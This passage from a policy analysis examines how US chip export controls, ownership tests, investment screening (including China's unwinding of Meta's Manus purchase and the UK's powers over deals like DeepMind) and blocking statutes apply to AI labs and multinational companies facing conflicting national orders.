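BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site or social network shows its users, because it thinks they do not pose the same threat. Presumably, ByteDance could rent chips to run TikTok's feed, but its supplier would need a licence before ByteDance could train a large language model on them. The same chips can do both, so the supplier has to find out what its customer is running.

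The new requirement covers chips sent or transferred abroad. A data centre in Virginia whose chips never left the United States would therefore seem to fall outside it, even if its customer were Chinese. That is strange for a rule about remote access, and Congress's Remote Access Security Act could close this sort of gap.

The rule's second part now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the sales. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes this reporting as a monthly duty.

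A parent test alone can't catch a local company that buys chips and passes them on to someone else. US officials suspect that Megaspeed did this with Nvidia chips. Stan calls Megaspeed a Singapore company, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, calls it a Chinese one, which suggests how hard it can be for an exporter to determine a buyer's nationality. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

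A Google lab in Singapore doesn't need a licence to receive American chips because Alphabet is American, but a Singaporean university or the local office of a French lab does. The US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their status under export law. Singapore and Malaysia are free to regulate data centres on their own territory, but the operators still need American permission for what they do with American chips.

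### Paying for a finished model

A Chinese-owned lab that can't buy or rent chips may still be able to use a model that an American company has trained. *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (Atlantic Council, 2026) cites a 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military, but that list mainly limits what the Defense Department buys. Export law did not stop the subsidiaries from becoming customers.

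Bringing back the Affiliates Rule would not by itself close this gap. The Pentagon's list is not one of the lists the rule extends, and querying a model on someone else's server probably isn't an export. The Atlantic Council still considers expanding the rule a good start, and wants AI companies and their resellers to have to identify their customers' ultimate owners.

For now each developer sets its own policy. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its protections, though in the summer of 2026 it suspended users connected to Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic has the strictest policy. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* reports that in September 2025 it decided to cut off companies that are more than 50% owned by a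 Chinese parent. The government's Affiliates Rule has nearly the same threshold but also covers exact 50–50 joint ventures.

A developer that refuses these customers loses the revenue, and they can go to a competitor. The policy also depends on customers being honest about who they are. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. If that is right, each account averaged fewer than 1,200 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A developer that checked only declared ownership, or only each account's usage, would probably have missed most of these accounts.

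### Does ownership show what goes home?

All of these rules assume that a parent can get whatever its subsidiary has. The research on foreign R&D centres gives some reason to doubt this, since many subsidiaries sent their parents little or nothing. A Singapore lab that works mostly for local customers might send its parent very little.

However, those studies were about ideas and know-how, whereas training a model on rented chips produces a file. The parent can copy that file even if no one in Singapore explains how it works, and can replace the subsidiary's directors if they refuse to share it. A clean record offers little assurance, since the parent could ask for the weights at any time. So ownership seems like a good test for chips and computing power.

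The case is weaker for the Affiliates Rule, because some listings cover every item under American export law. A lab that writes software for Malaysian hospitals could need a licence for an ordinary American server because two listed companies own half of its holding company. It can ask for an exclusion, but the interagency committee must agree unanimously that the lab poses no significant risk of passing goods to its listed owners. The research suggests that the committee might ask for evidence that the lab has no joint teams or staff exchanges with its owners, and for records of who has opened its files. A lab that could provide both would have a decent argument.

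How much a parent company gains from its subsidiary's access to a finished model depends on how the subsidiary uses it. An employee in Singapore who asks a model to fix a bug gives the parent almost nothing, but a team that distils the model gives it something close to a copy. Google's policy of serving the subsidiary but banning distillation reflects this difference better than a ban on Chinese ownership would. However, the policy only works if Google can detect distillation, and the alleged Alibaba accounts suggest that this is hard.

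Critics of the Affiliates Rule mostly object to the work of checking ownership, not the number of licences. BIS expected only about 200 extra applications a year from its changes to the Entity List and the military list. Exporters could previously compare a customer's name with a list, but under the rule they would have to know who owns each foreign customer. An exporter that knows a listed company owns a share of a customer, but can't find out how much, must resolve the uncertainty, apply for a licence or find an exception. It is liable for mistakes even if it acted in good faith. Thea Kendler, a former senior Commerce official, told Axios that companies would have to make these checks even if they had nothing to do with China, and questioned whether smaller ones could manage.

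BIS says exporters should already be checking who owns their customers to comply with Treasury sanctions. That is reasonable for a chipmaker with a compliance department, but less so for a small supplier that has so far only checked customers' names against a list. The headquarters test for chips is probably simpler to apply, because it is usually easier to find out where a company is headquartered than who holds 15% of its shares.

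Companies can also restructure to escape either test. A parent can reduce its stake to 49%, or a group can move its headquarters. Spyware companies have used similar tactics for years. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, set up a subsidiary abroad to reach the European market after export controls restricted it. The Atlantic Council therefore wants regulators to track the people who run and own restricted companies, since spyware founders often reappear at new firms. This fits the research on tacit knowledge, which moves with people even if the company's name changes.

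For an AI lab, a change of headquarters could mean two different things. If the founders and engineers leave China, they take their know-how with them. The American rules have then arguably done some good, and China has more reason than the United States to object. If only the registration and a few executives move, engineers in China may go on working with the models that the Singapore company trains. An exporter would have trouble telling from company records which kind of move had taken place.

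## Can a country stop the sale of a lab, or reach one that has moved away?

The chip rules can restrict a foreign-owned lab, but they don't change who owns it. Governments control ownership through investment screening, the review of company purchases on national security grounds. In April 2026 China used it to undo an American company's purchase of Manus, the AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Britain had no comparable power over most technology companies when Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

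### How screening works

A government can review a purchase when it gives the buyer enough influence over a company. In the most sensitive sectors, the buyer must notify the government and wait for an answer. The government can also review deals it was not notified about, sometimes years later. It may approve a deal, prohibit it, or allow it on conditions, such as a promise to keep certain research in the country. If the deal has already closed, the government can order the buyer to sell.

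| | China | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals the government can review | Direct or indirect foreign investment in China that may affect national security | Anyone gaining control of a company or asset with a link to the UK | Foreign control of a US business, and some smaller stakes |
| Compulsory notification | Control of a company in a listed sector | More than 25% of a company that does specified work in 17 sectors | Some deals involving critical technology or a foreign government |
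| Time limit for calling in a deal | None stated | Six months after the minister learns of it, and usually no more than five years after the deal | None |
| Challenge in court | No | Yes | Very limited |

Under China's Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in January 2021, a buyer with less than half the shares has control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). The British competition authority decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, but Microsoft's position might well meet the Chinese definition. The sectors listed in the Measures include "key technologies" and important information technology, which are broad enough to cover most AI companies.

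A Chinese review can have three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last stage. The parties can use this time to answer questions and change the deal.

### The sale of Manus

Xiao Hong set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in 2022, and its engineers built the first version of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as coding or market research with little supervision. A Singapore company with almost the same name followed in about 2023, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis of the case published by the legal directory Chambers. The company doesn't train its own model, and the agent runs on Western ones, as Crellin (2026) notes in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

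Manus became famous when it launched in March 2025. Weeks later the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. The investment drew questions from the US Treasury about Manus's Chinese links, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows*. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer. 宋 (2026), in *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期*, reports that the company laid off most of its roughly 120 staff in China and kept a core of just over 40. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

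Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying the company. Neither company published a price. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that it was over $2 billion, and other press estimates reached $2.5 billion. Meta said no Chinese ownership would remain.

On 8 January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would assess the deal against its rules on export controls, data transfers, outward investment and cross-border acquisitions. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and told them not to leave China for the time being. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada calls this an exit ban. Chambers notes that the Journal described it as guidance rather than a formal ban, and that the ministry said on 2 April it was not aware of the matter. The difference may have mattered little to the founders,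 because an informal request from the Chinese state is hard to refuse.

On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry that houses the screening office, published a one-sentence decision. It prohibited foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project and ordered the parties to undo the deal. O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026) calls this the first order to undo a completed deal under the Measures.

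Meta said the purchase was legal but didn't challenge the order. At the start of June it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to News Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). It also told its own employees to stop using Manus for new work. The founders discussed raising about $1 billion towards a buyback. In August the Chinese technology company Tencent and two other earlier investors, HSG and ZhenFund, agreed to buy Meta's shares for roughly what Meta had paid, according to a Nikkei Asia report in 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced the separation on 11 August, and by early September the company was independent again under its founders.

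### What gave China jurisdiction?

China's Foreign Investment Law covers direct and indirect foreign investment within China, but Meta had bought a company in Singapore. Under the traditional rule in *Barcelona Traction*, that company was Singaporean wherever its engineers came from. The NDRC gave no reasons, so lawyers have had to infer its argument.

A country might claim the power to stop a sale because the technology originated there. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) argues that the NDRC looked at where engineers had developed Manus, where they had gained their expertise, and how the intellectual property had left the original Chinese company. But a legal test based on origin never expires, so China could use it to veto a sale in 2040 even if engineers in Singapore had rewritten all the code by then. It is also unclear how much of Manus originated in China, since the underlying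 models were Western. 宋 argues that other companies could copy the rest fairly easily and that Manus's main asset was being the first agent that users around the world had heard of.

The staff give China a firmer basis for jurisdiction in one respect, because a state may regulate its own citizens abroad. But that would justify orders to the founders, not to Meta. If it were enough that the founders learned their skills in China, the NDRC could also review the sale of a start-up that Chinese graduates founded in California.

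A third argument concerns the transfer of assets from Beijing to Singapore. CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction* (2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm JT&N, treats the move and the sale as one arrangement. When the group decided to relocate in June 2025, a Beijing company still held the core business. The group then moved the key people and technology abroad, and Meta bought the relocated business. This seems the best of the three arguments, because China clearly had jurisdiction over a Beijing company that was giving away its business.

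The argument that the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta were one arrangement has two weaknesses. First, Meta had no part in the move, and the parties reportedly negotiated the sale in ten days, months later. The founders may well have hoped to sell to a foreign buyer eventually, but that would make the move and the sale one arrangement only in a loose sense. Second, the remedy doesn't match the complaint. If the transfer to Singapore was the offence, China could have ordered the technology back to Beijing. The order instead removed Meta as the owner, and the published text doesn't require the company to move back.

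Lawyers also disagree about whether anything was left in China for Meta to buy. Morgan Lewis says the original Chinese entity had been dissolved, while the JT&N lawyers describe domestic companies that kept only the non-core business. If Meta's purchase included a surviving Chinese subsidiary, it was an indirect investment in China on an ordinary reading of the law, though perhaps a trivial one. If it didn't, the NDRC has to read the law more broadly to cover the purchase.

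Chambers offers a possible basis for China's jurisdiction over Meta's purchase of Manus. It notes that the decision refers to the Manus "project" rather than to any company, and suggests that the NDRC saw a single continuous project that started in China and later changed its legal structure. On this view, the project's Chinese beginnings give China jurisdiction, Meta's purchase only prompted the review, and the word "indirectly" connects the offshore sale to the onshore activity. But "indirectly" more naturally describes an investor who reaches a Chinese business through a chain of companies, which still requires a Chinese business at the end of the chain. Chambers concedes that the decision doesn't identify the legal link, and that it is hard to say in advance how much connection with China is enough.

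The other laws available to Beijing fitted the case even less well. Morgan Lewis finds no entry for AI agents or large language models in China's catalogue of controlled technologies, and export controls don't allow officials to undo a sale. Zhou gives export controls more weight, but thinks the transfer of AI algorithms was a serious concern only if the technology falls into a controlled category. Merger law does allow officials to undo a deal, but O'Melveny notes that the competition authority would have had to find evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasoning.

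A security review avoided these difficulties. Its result is final under Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law, so no Chinese court will decide whether the NDRC's reading was right. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* argues that the choice of theory is important for other start-ups that have moved abroad, because it determines which of them Beijing can still reach. The NDRC has an obvious reason not to choose a theory, since doing so could limit its reach.

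### Why Meta and Singapore went along

Neither Meta nor Manus was based in China, and Trivium China doubted at first that the order could be enforced. But a government can put pressure on people and revenue within its reach. The founders had ties to China and had reportedly been told to stay there. Meta's social networks are blocked in China, but Chinese companies spend heavily on advertising to its users elsewhere, and the Asia Pacific Foundation thinks this probably explains why Meta complied. Morgan Lewis concludes that enforcement depends on how many ties the parties still have with China. A buyer with no Chinese revenue, dealing with founders whose families had also left, might have ignored the order.

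As the host country, Singapore could have objected to China undoing the sale of a company on its territory. It said nothing publicly until July, when Chee Hong Tat, the minister for national development, said that China had not broken Singapore's laws. According to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026), he also said that a company's home country decides, on national security grounds, whether the company may move to Singapore. He added that Singapore respects the security concerns of both China and the United States.

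This is a practical position for a small country that trades with both, and it means a company can't rely on Singapore to protect it from the country it left. The minister used "home country" to mean the country the company came from, not the one where it now had its headquarters, so he accepted much of the premise of China's claim.

The American government also said little. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* suggests that Washington was already uneasy about the deal, so it was in a poor position to protest when China stopped it.

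### What the order could and could not undo

The order did change who owned the company. The buyers were largely the investors Meta had paid out months before. In December, Meta paid about 20 times Manus's annual recurring revenue. By June that revenue had grown to $400–500 million, so the same price was only four or five times revenue. Some of the growth came from Meta's advertising system, though, and might not last without it.

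After the sale, Manus had Chinese investors but wasn't clearly a Chinese company again. In its August notice, it said it would keep storing data in the United States and Singapore. In October it raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). It had also reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China that could lead to a Hong Kong listing. Its new largest shareholder, Tencent, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and would also be foreign under a strict test of incorporation, so Beijing evidently cared about where the owners were based.

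On 23 and 24 August, Manus also deleted some users' data from after the sale, citing regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions. Users could back up the data beforehand and restore it afterwards, so the company would have lost little. The purpose may have been to separate out records created under Meta's ownership.

The order could not take back what Meta had learned. Manus's engineers had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and the two companies shared data until June. The research on reverse knowledge transfer suggests that working side by side is the most effective way to pass on know-how, and Meta had about five months of it. If 宋 is right that Manus's technology was easy to copy, Meta may have learned little that was hard to find elsewhere. But the buyer of a lab that trained frontier models could copy the weights on the first day, and nobody could prove that it had deleted every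 copy.

Manus also lost some of its lead during its months under Meta, as the large model developers built agents into their own products. 宋 thinks Manus missed its best opportunity.

### Could Britain have stopped the sale of DeepMind?

In January 2014 Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind. At the time, British ministers could intervene in a merger on national security grounds, but, with a few exceptions, only if the target's British turnover was above £70 million or the deal created or increased a share of 25% or more of the supply of some product. DeepMind had almost no revenue and no product on the market, so ministers very probably had no power to intervene.

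The National Security and Investment Act 2021 removed these thresholds from January 2022. Buyers must notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of a company that does specified work in any of 17 sectors, including AI. A deal completed without the required approval is legally void. A minister can also call in other deals for review, including some that give the buyer only "material influence" over a company's policy.

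The Act makes notification compulsory for only some AI work. The 2021 regulations cover AI that identifies or tracks objects, people or events, and AI for advanced robotics or cyber security. In early 2014 DeepMind was best known for software that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Had the Act applied then, a lawyer could have argued either way about whether that work was covered, but the government could have called in the deal even if notification was not compulsory.

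A government review probably wouldn't have blocked Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, since the buyer came from an allied country and DeepMind had no obvious military use. A minister could more realistically have set conditions, such as requiring Google to ask before moving the lab's senior research managers abroad or to keep certain work in London. But the minister would have had to foresee in 2014 why those conditions mattered. That is difficult because a young lab's sale comes up for review before anyone can tell how important the lab will be.

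The Act's five-year limit doesn't solve this problem, because a minister also has to act within six months of learning about a deal. Newspapers covered the DeepMind sale at once, so the window would have closed in the summer of 2014, before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading Go player in 2016. A minister can't use the Act on the sale now either, because it covers only deals completed since 12 November 2020.

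Britain has used the Act to undo a completed deal. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent company, took control of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales, in July 2021. In November 2022 the government ordered it to sell at least 86% of the factory, which the American company Vishay later bought. A factory is much easier to hand over than an AI lab, because its buildings and machines stay where they are.

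The Act is also clearer than the Chinese law about companies that have moved abroad. It covers foreign companies that do some of their work in the UK or supply goods or services to people there. If a London lab moved to Singapore and then sold itself to an American company, Britain could call in the sale for review as long as the lab still had British customers. Enforcement would be harder, since a minister can give orders about conduct abroad only to people and companies with certain ties to the UK, such as British nationals and firms that do business there. A minister could therefore give orders to Meta or Google, but might not be able to if the buyer had no British business.

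### Can the Act reach changes inside a group?

The Act can cover some changes within a corporate group, but probably not the ones that matter most for DeepMind. It applies when somebody gains control of a company or an asset, even if both sides have the same ultimate parent. Google would therefore have to consider whether it had to notify the government if it moved the shares in DeepMind's British companies from one Alphabet subsidiary to another. In 2025 the government said it planned to exempt some internal reorganisations from compulsory notification, on the reasonable view that most carry little risk.

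Assets include software, source code, designs and trade secrets, so they would very likely include model weights. In July 2022 the government used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. If the London lab assigned its code or weights to Google in California, a minister could in principle call in that transfer too. However, the power applies only if someone gains a new right to use the asset, or can use or direct it more than before, and Google probably already has full use of the lab's code and weights.

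The Act also could not have stopped Google from moving authority over Gemini to California in August 2026, because the move gave Alphabet no new shares, votes or rights. Parliament could extend the Act to cover moving a lab's leadership abroad, but a minister would then review appointments and transfers in many ordinary companies. A condition attached when a lab is sold would be much more targeted, though it could apply only to future sales.

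### American and Chinese investment rules

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. A 2018 law also lets it review some investments that don't give the buyer control, if the business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It has no deadline for reviewing deals that nobody reported to it. In August 2020, after CFIUS reviewed one such deal, ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, the president ordered ByteDance to sell the American TikTok business it had built on that purchase. The sale took more than five years, another act of Congress and a Supreme Court case. In January 2026 ByteDance kept 19.9% of a new joint venture with mostly American owners. By contrast, Manus separated from Meta within four months of China's order, partly because neither company fought it.

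The United States also screens outgoing investment. Since 2 January 2025 Americans have had to notify the Treasury of certain investments in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and have been barred from making others. An investment in an AI company is forbidden if the company is developing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires notification above 10²³. A company like Manus, which builds on other companies' models, could fall below both thresholds, although other parts of the rules depend on what the system is for.

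These rules encourage Chinese start-ups to move. According to Morgan Lewis, American investors ask a Chinese company to close its offices, relocate its engineers and stop serving Chinese customers before they invest. Each step lowers the risk of trouble with American officials, but Chinese officials may see it as evidence that the company is taking Chinese technology abroad. Morgan Lewis also suggests that China's claim over Manus gives American officials a reason to keep treating such companies as Chinese.

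That last point may be overstated. The American rules define a Chinese company by its headquarters, place of incorporation, main place of business and ownership. A Singapore company counts if Chinese citizens own half of it, regardless of what Beijing claims. China's order doesn't make an otherwise exempt company meet that definition, though it may lead the Treasury to examine the company more closely.

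In December 2025, Congress gave the rules on outward investment a firmer legal basis by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the new regulations, and as of May 2026 investors still had no way to get an advisory opinion on a planned deal.

China's State Council, its cabinet, adopted the Regulations on Outward Investment ten days before the Manus order, and they took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation, they require approval for a very wide range of dealings with Chinese-linked technology and personnel, with fines of up to 10% of a deal's value. Singapore Management University quotes its finance professor Fu Fangjian, who sees the rules as an extra administrative step rather than a turn against investing abroad. Chinese state media have similarly said that companies may still expand overseas,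 according to Asia Times, as long as they avoid "Singapore washing", a move to Singapore that hides a company's Chinese roots.

The new rules would partly solve the legal problem in the Manus case. If a start-up needs permission before it moves its engineers and code to Singapore, Beijing can refuse while the company is still in China, where nobody disputes its jurisdiction. But founders who expect a refusal may leave earlier, before they have built anything worth reviewing, or never start a company in China. Trivium China raised this concern about the Manus decision, and it applies at least as strongly to a rule that covers every start-up with plans to move.

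## What happens when two countries give one company opposite orders?

Singapore did not object when Beijing made Meta give up Manus, so the companies did not face conflicting orders. In other cases, host countries have objected. If the host country requires a subsidiary to do what the home country has forbidden, the company has to break one of the two orders.

### Trailers for China and geophones for the Soviet Union

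In 1964 Fruehauf-France, which made truck trailers, took a large order from the French truck maker Berliet. Berliet meant to export the equipment to China, according to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned about two-thirds of Fruehauf-France, and Americans held five of the eight seats on its board. At the time the United States banned almost all trade with China, and in January 1965 the US Treasury told Fruehauf Corporation to have the contract stopped. Berliet refused to cancel and threatened to claim more than five million francs in damages.

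The minority French directors went to a commercial court, which appointed an administrator to run Fruehauf-France for three months and carry out the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld this in May 1965, reasoning that a judge should put the company's interests above the personal interests of some shareholders, even if they hold the majority. Breaking the contract would have ruined the company's finances and put more than 600 people out of work. The Treasury then accepted that the American parent in Detroit no longer controlled its subsidiary, and took no action against it.

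In 1982, a Dutch court addressed a question the French judges had not needed to decide, whether the United States could regulate a foreign company. Sensor Nederland, whose ultimate parent was in Houston, had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones for delivery to the Soviet Union, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V.* Geophones detect vibrations in the ground and are used to search for oil. That June, President Reagan extended American sanctions over martial law in Poland to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, in order to delay a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. Sensor told its customer that it had to obey, and the customer sued.

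The District Court in The Hague decided that Dutch law governed the contract, then rejected the possible grounds for American jurisdiction. Sensor was a Dutch company because it was incorporated in the Netherlands, and a 1956 treaty with the United States recognised companies on that basis. The protective ground did not cover an ordinary foreign policy aim, and selling non-American goods to the Soviet Union did not have a direct and unlawful effect inside the United States. The court ordered Sensor to deliver the goods, with a fine for each day of delay.

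Sensor would have had a stronger argument for obeying Washington if it had been selling access to a model on Californian servers, because the United States would then also have had a territorial claim.

The French government ordered Dresser France, another American-owned company, to ship compressors for the same pipeline, and the company did. The United States then barred Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology, and its parent cut the French engineers off from a company computer in Pittsburgh that held technical data they relied on. The French government could not restore that access. Even some lawyers in the Reagan administration, apparently a minority, doubted the legal basis for stopping European contracts, according to press reports cited in *The Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (2016). Reagan lifted the sanctions that November, after strong protests from European governments.

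### Nexperia

Nexperia, the chipmaker that Britain made sell its Welsh factory, is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Cars and consumer electronics use its simple chips in huge numbers. In December 2024 the United States added Wingtech to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) explains that the Affiliates Rule extended these restrictions to Nexperia on 29 September 2025.

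The next day the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a law that no minister had used since 1952. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, improperly transferred money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions. For a year, Nexperia could not move parts of the business or dismiss its executives without permission.

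On 4 October China's commerce ministry forbade Nexperia's Chinese factories and their subcontractors to export certain finished parts. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe, but factories in China packaged about 70% of its chips. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda had to close a factory in Mexico, according to AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025). On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order, citing Chinese steps to restore supplies. The Chinese ministry welcomed this but wanted the order withdrawn completely.

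However, Wingtech did not get its company back. On 7 October, at the request of other Nexperia directors, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. A Wingtech subsidiary still owns the shares but has lost its majority of the votes. China says the Dutch ministry pushed for this ruling, which the ministry denies. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary of its February 2026 decision to keep these measures, states that the minister's order played no role. But the court doubted the management partly because Nexperia had stopped keeping its agreements with the ministry, so the government's wishes did matter indirectly.

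The court's measures have outlasted the minister's order, probably because a government can suspend its own order during trade talks but not a court's.

Both sides then went to court at home. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia in China for about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of full control. In August a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets, as well as Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia has sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for $2 billion in claimed damages, and Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that a Dutch court also granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU.

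By November the two courts were giving opposite orders. On 2 November the Dongguan court made a ruling that Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia from selling assets or intellectual property. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber forbade Wingtech to use the ruling that way and gave the company seven days to withdraw two of its claims in China. According to Wingtech's filing, described in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), most of these obligations carry fines of €5 million per day or violation. The fines are capped at €100 million per obligation, which a daily fine would reach in 20 days, and at €300 million in total.

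Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the Dutch ruling has no effect in China. It also warned that anyone who helps breach the Chinese court's orders may be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). A Nexperia manager who sells a patent could therefore be following the Dutch ruling while breaking the Chinese orders.

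In practice, each court controls the part of the company on its own territory. The officials the Dutch court appointed say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them. The officials are also sounding out investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed a formal split, but they deny that they are seeking one.

Nexperia's two halves need each other's factories, which makes a split expensive. An AI company could split more easily because each half could keep a complete copy of its model's weights. Neither government could then stop the half in the other country from using them.

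### Laws against obeying foreign orders

The judges in these disputes relied mostly on ordinary company and contract law. Some governments also have blocking statutes, which forbid companies from obeying certain foreign extraterritorial rules.

Britain passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act in 1980, mainly out of anger at American competition cases against British companies. It lets a minister forbid people who do business in Britain to obey a foreign trade measure, or to hand over commercial documents held outside the foreign country. English courts may not enforce foreign judgments for multiple damages, such as the triple damages that American competition law allows. A British company that has paid such damages can sue to recover the part that exceeds the other side's actual loss.

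During the pipeline dispute, ministers used the Act to tell four companies, some of them American-owned, not to comply with Reagan's ban. One of them, the Scottish company John Brown, shipped its turbines, and the United States imposed sanctions on it. Ministers used the Act again in 1992 against American rules on trade with Cuba. There is no well-known case of Britain punishing a company for obeying American orders.

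The EU's blocking regulation dates from 1996 and originally concerned American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex. Companies incorporated in the EU, including American-owned ones, must not comply with those laws without the European Commission's permission. The Commission can give permission if refusing to comply would seriously harm the company. Companies can also sue for losses caused by these laws. When President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the EU added the restored American sanctions to the annex.

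The regulation has had more effect through private lawsuits than through fines. In 2020 a Rotterdam court refused to let a Dutch pipeline inspection company use the threat of American sanctions as an excuse for abandoning work in Iran, according to European Sanctions' *Dutch court says US secondary sanctions aren’t force majeure* (2020). In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the German telecoms company Telekom Deutschland had cancelled its contracts with the Iranian bank Bank Melli. The court held that a company need not normally explain why it ends a contract, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the American sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason.

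China introduced its blocking rules in January 2021 but did not use them for five years (Stephenson Harwood, *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries*, 2026). On 2 May 2026 the commerce ministry forbade everyone in China to apply American sanctions to five refineries that had allegedly bought Iranian oil. The order also binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that companies can apply for an exemption if they would suffer exceptional hardship.

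In April 2026 China also adopted a broader regulation, which can apply to any foreign measure it considers an improper use of jurisdiction, not only sanctions. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) explains that officials can make unannounced inspections and put foreign organisations that promote such measures on a "malicious entity list". China has used the regulation twice, both times to stop people from helping EU subsidy investigations. The first investigation concerned Nuctech, a security scanner maker, and the second JD.com's bid for a German retailer, as China Economic Review's *China orders entities not to assist EU's JD.com probe* (2026) reports.

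A 2021 Chinese law lets Chinese companies and citizens sue anyone who harms them by carrying out discriminatory foreign measures. Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, is suing the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million that the banks froze under American sanctions. If the American government made Microsoft cut off its Beijing researchers' access to a model, the researchers might try a similar claim against Microsoft's Chinese subsidiary.

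### How parents choose

A company under opposite orders usually tries first to remove the conflict. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans while an American investment firm was buying the bank. Austria opened proceedings under the EU regulation. BAWAG then got American permission to keep the customers and reopened the accounts, and Austria dropped the case. Other companies leave the market and say that it was no longer profitable, which is hard to disprove.

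If neither government gives way, the parent company has a strong reason to obey whichever can hurt it more. Telekom Deutschland risked a German fine of up to €500,000. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, had revenue of about €80 billion in 2019, roughly half from the United States. A 1 in 80,000 chance of losing a year's American revenue would therefore have had the same expected cost as being sure to receive the maximum German fine. This leaves out damages and harm to the company's reputation, but these would have to be enormous to change the conclusion.

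Sometimes a country other than the United States or the company's home country has the most leverage. China could hurt Nexperia's customers by blocking its exports, and the Dutch minister suspended his order within seven weeks. Wingtech has chosen to fight in the Netherlands because the fines are limited and Nexperia, which it wants back, is worth much more.

An order to stop a service is easier to enforce than an order to continue one, because running the service takes many people and machines working together, but a single administrator may be able to switch it off.

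### Data held abroad

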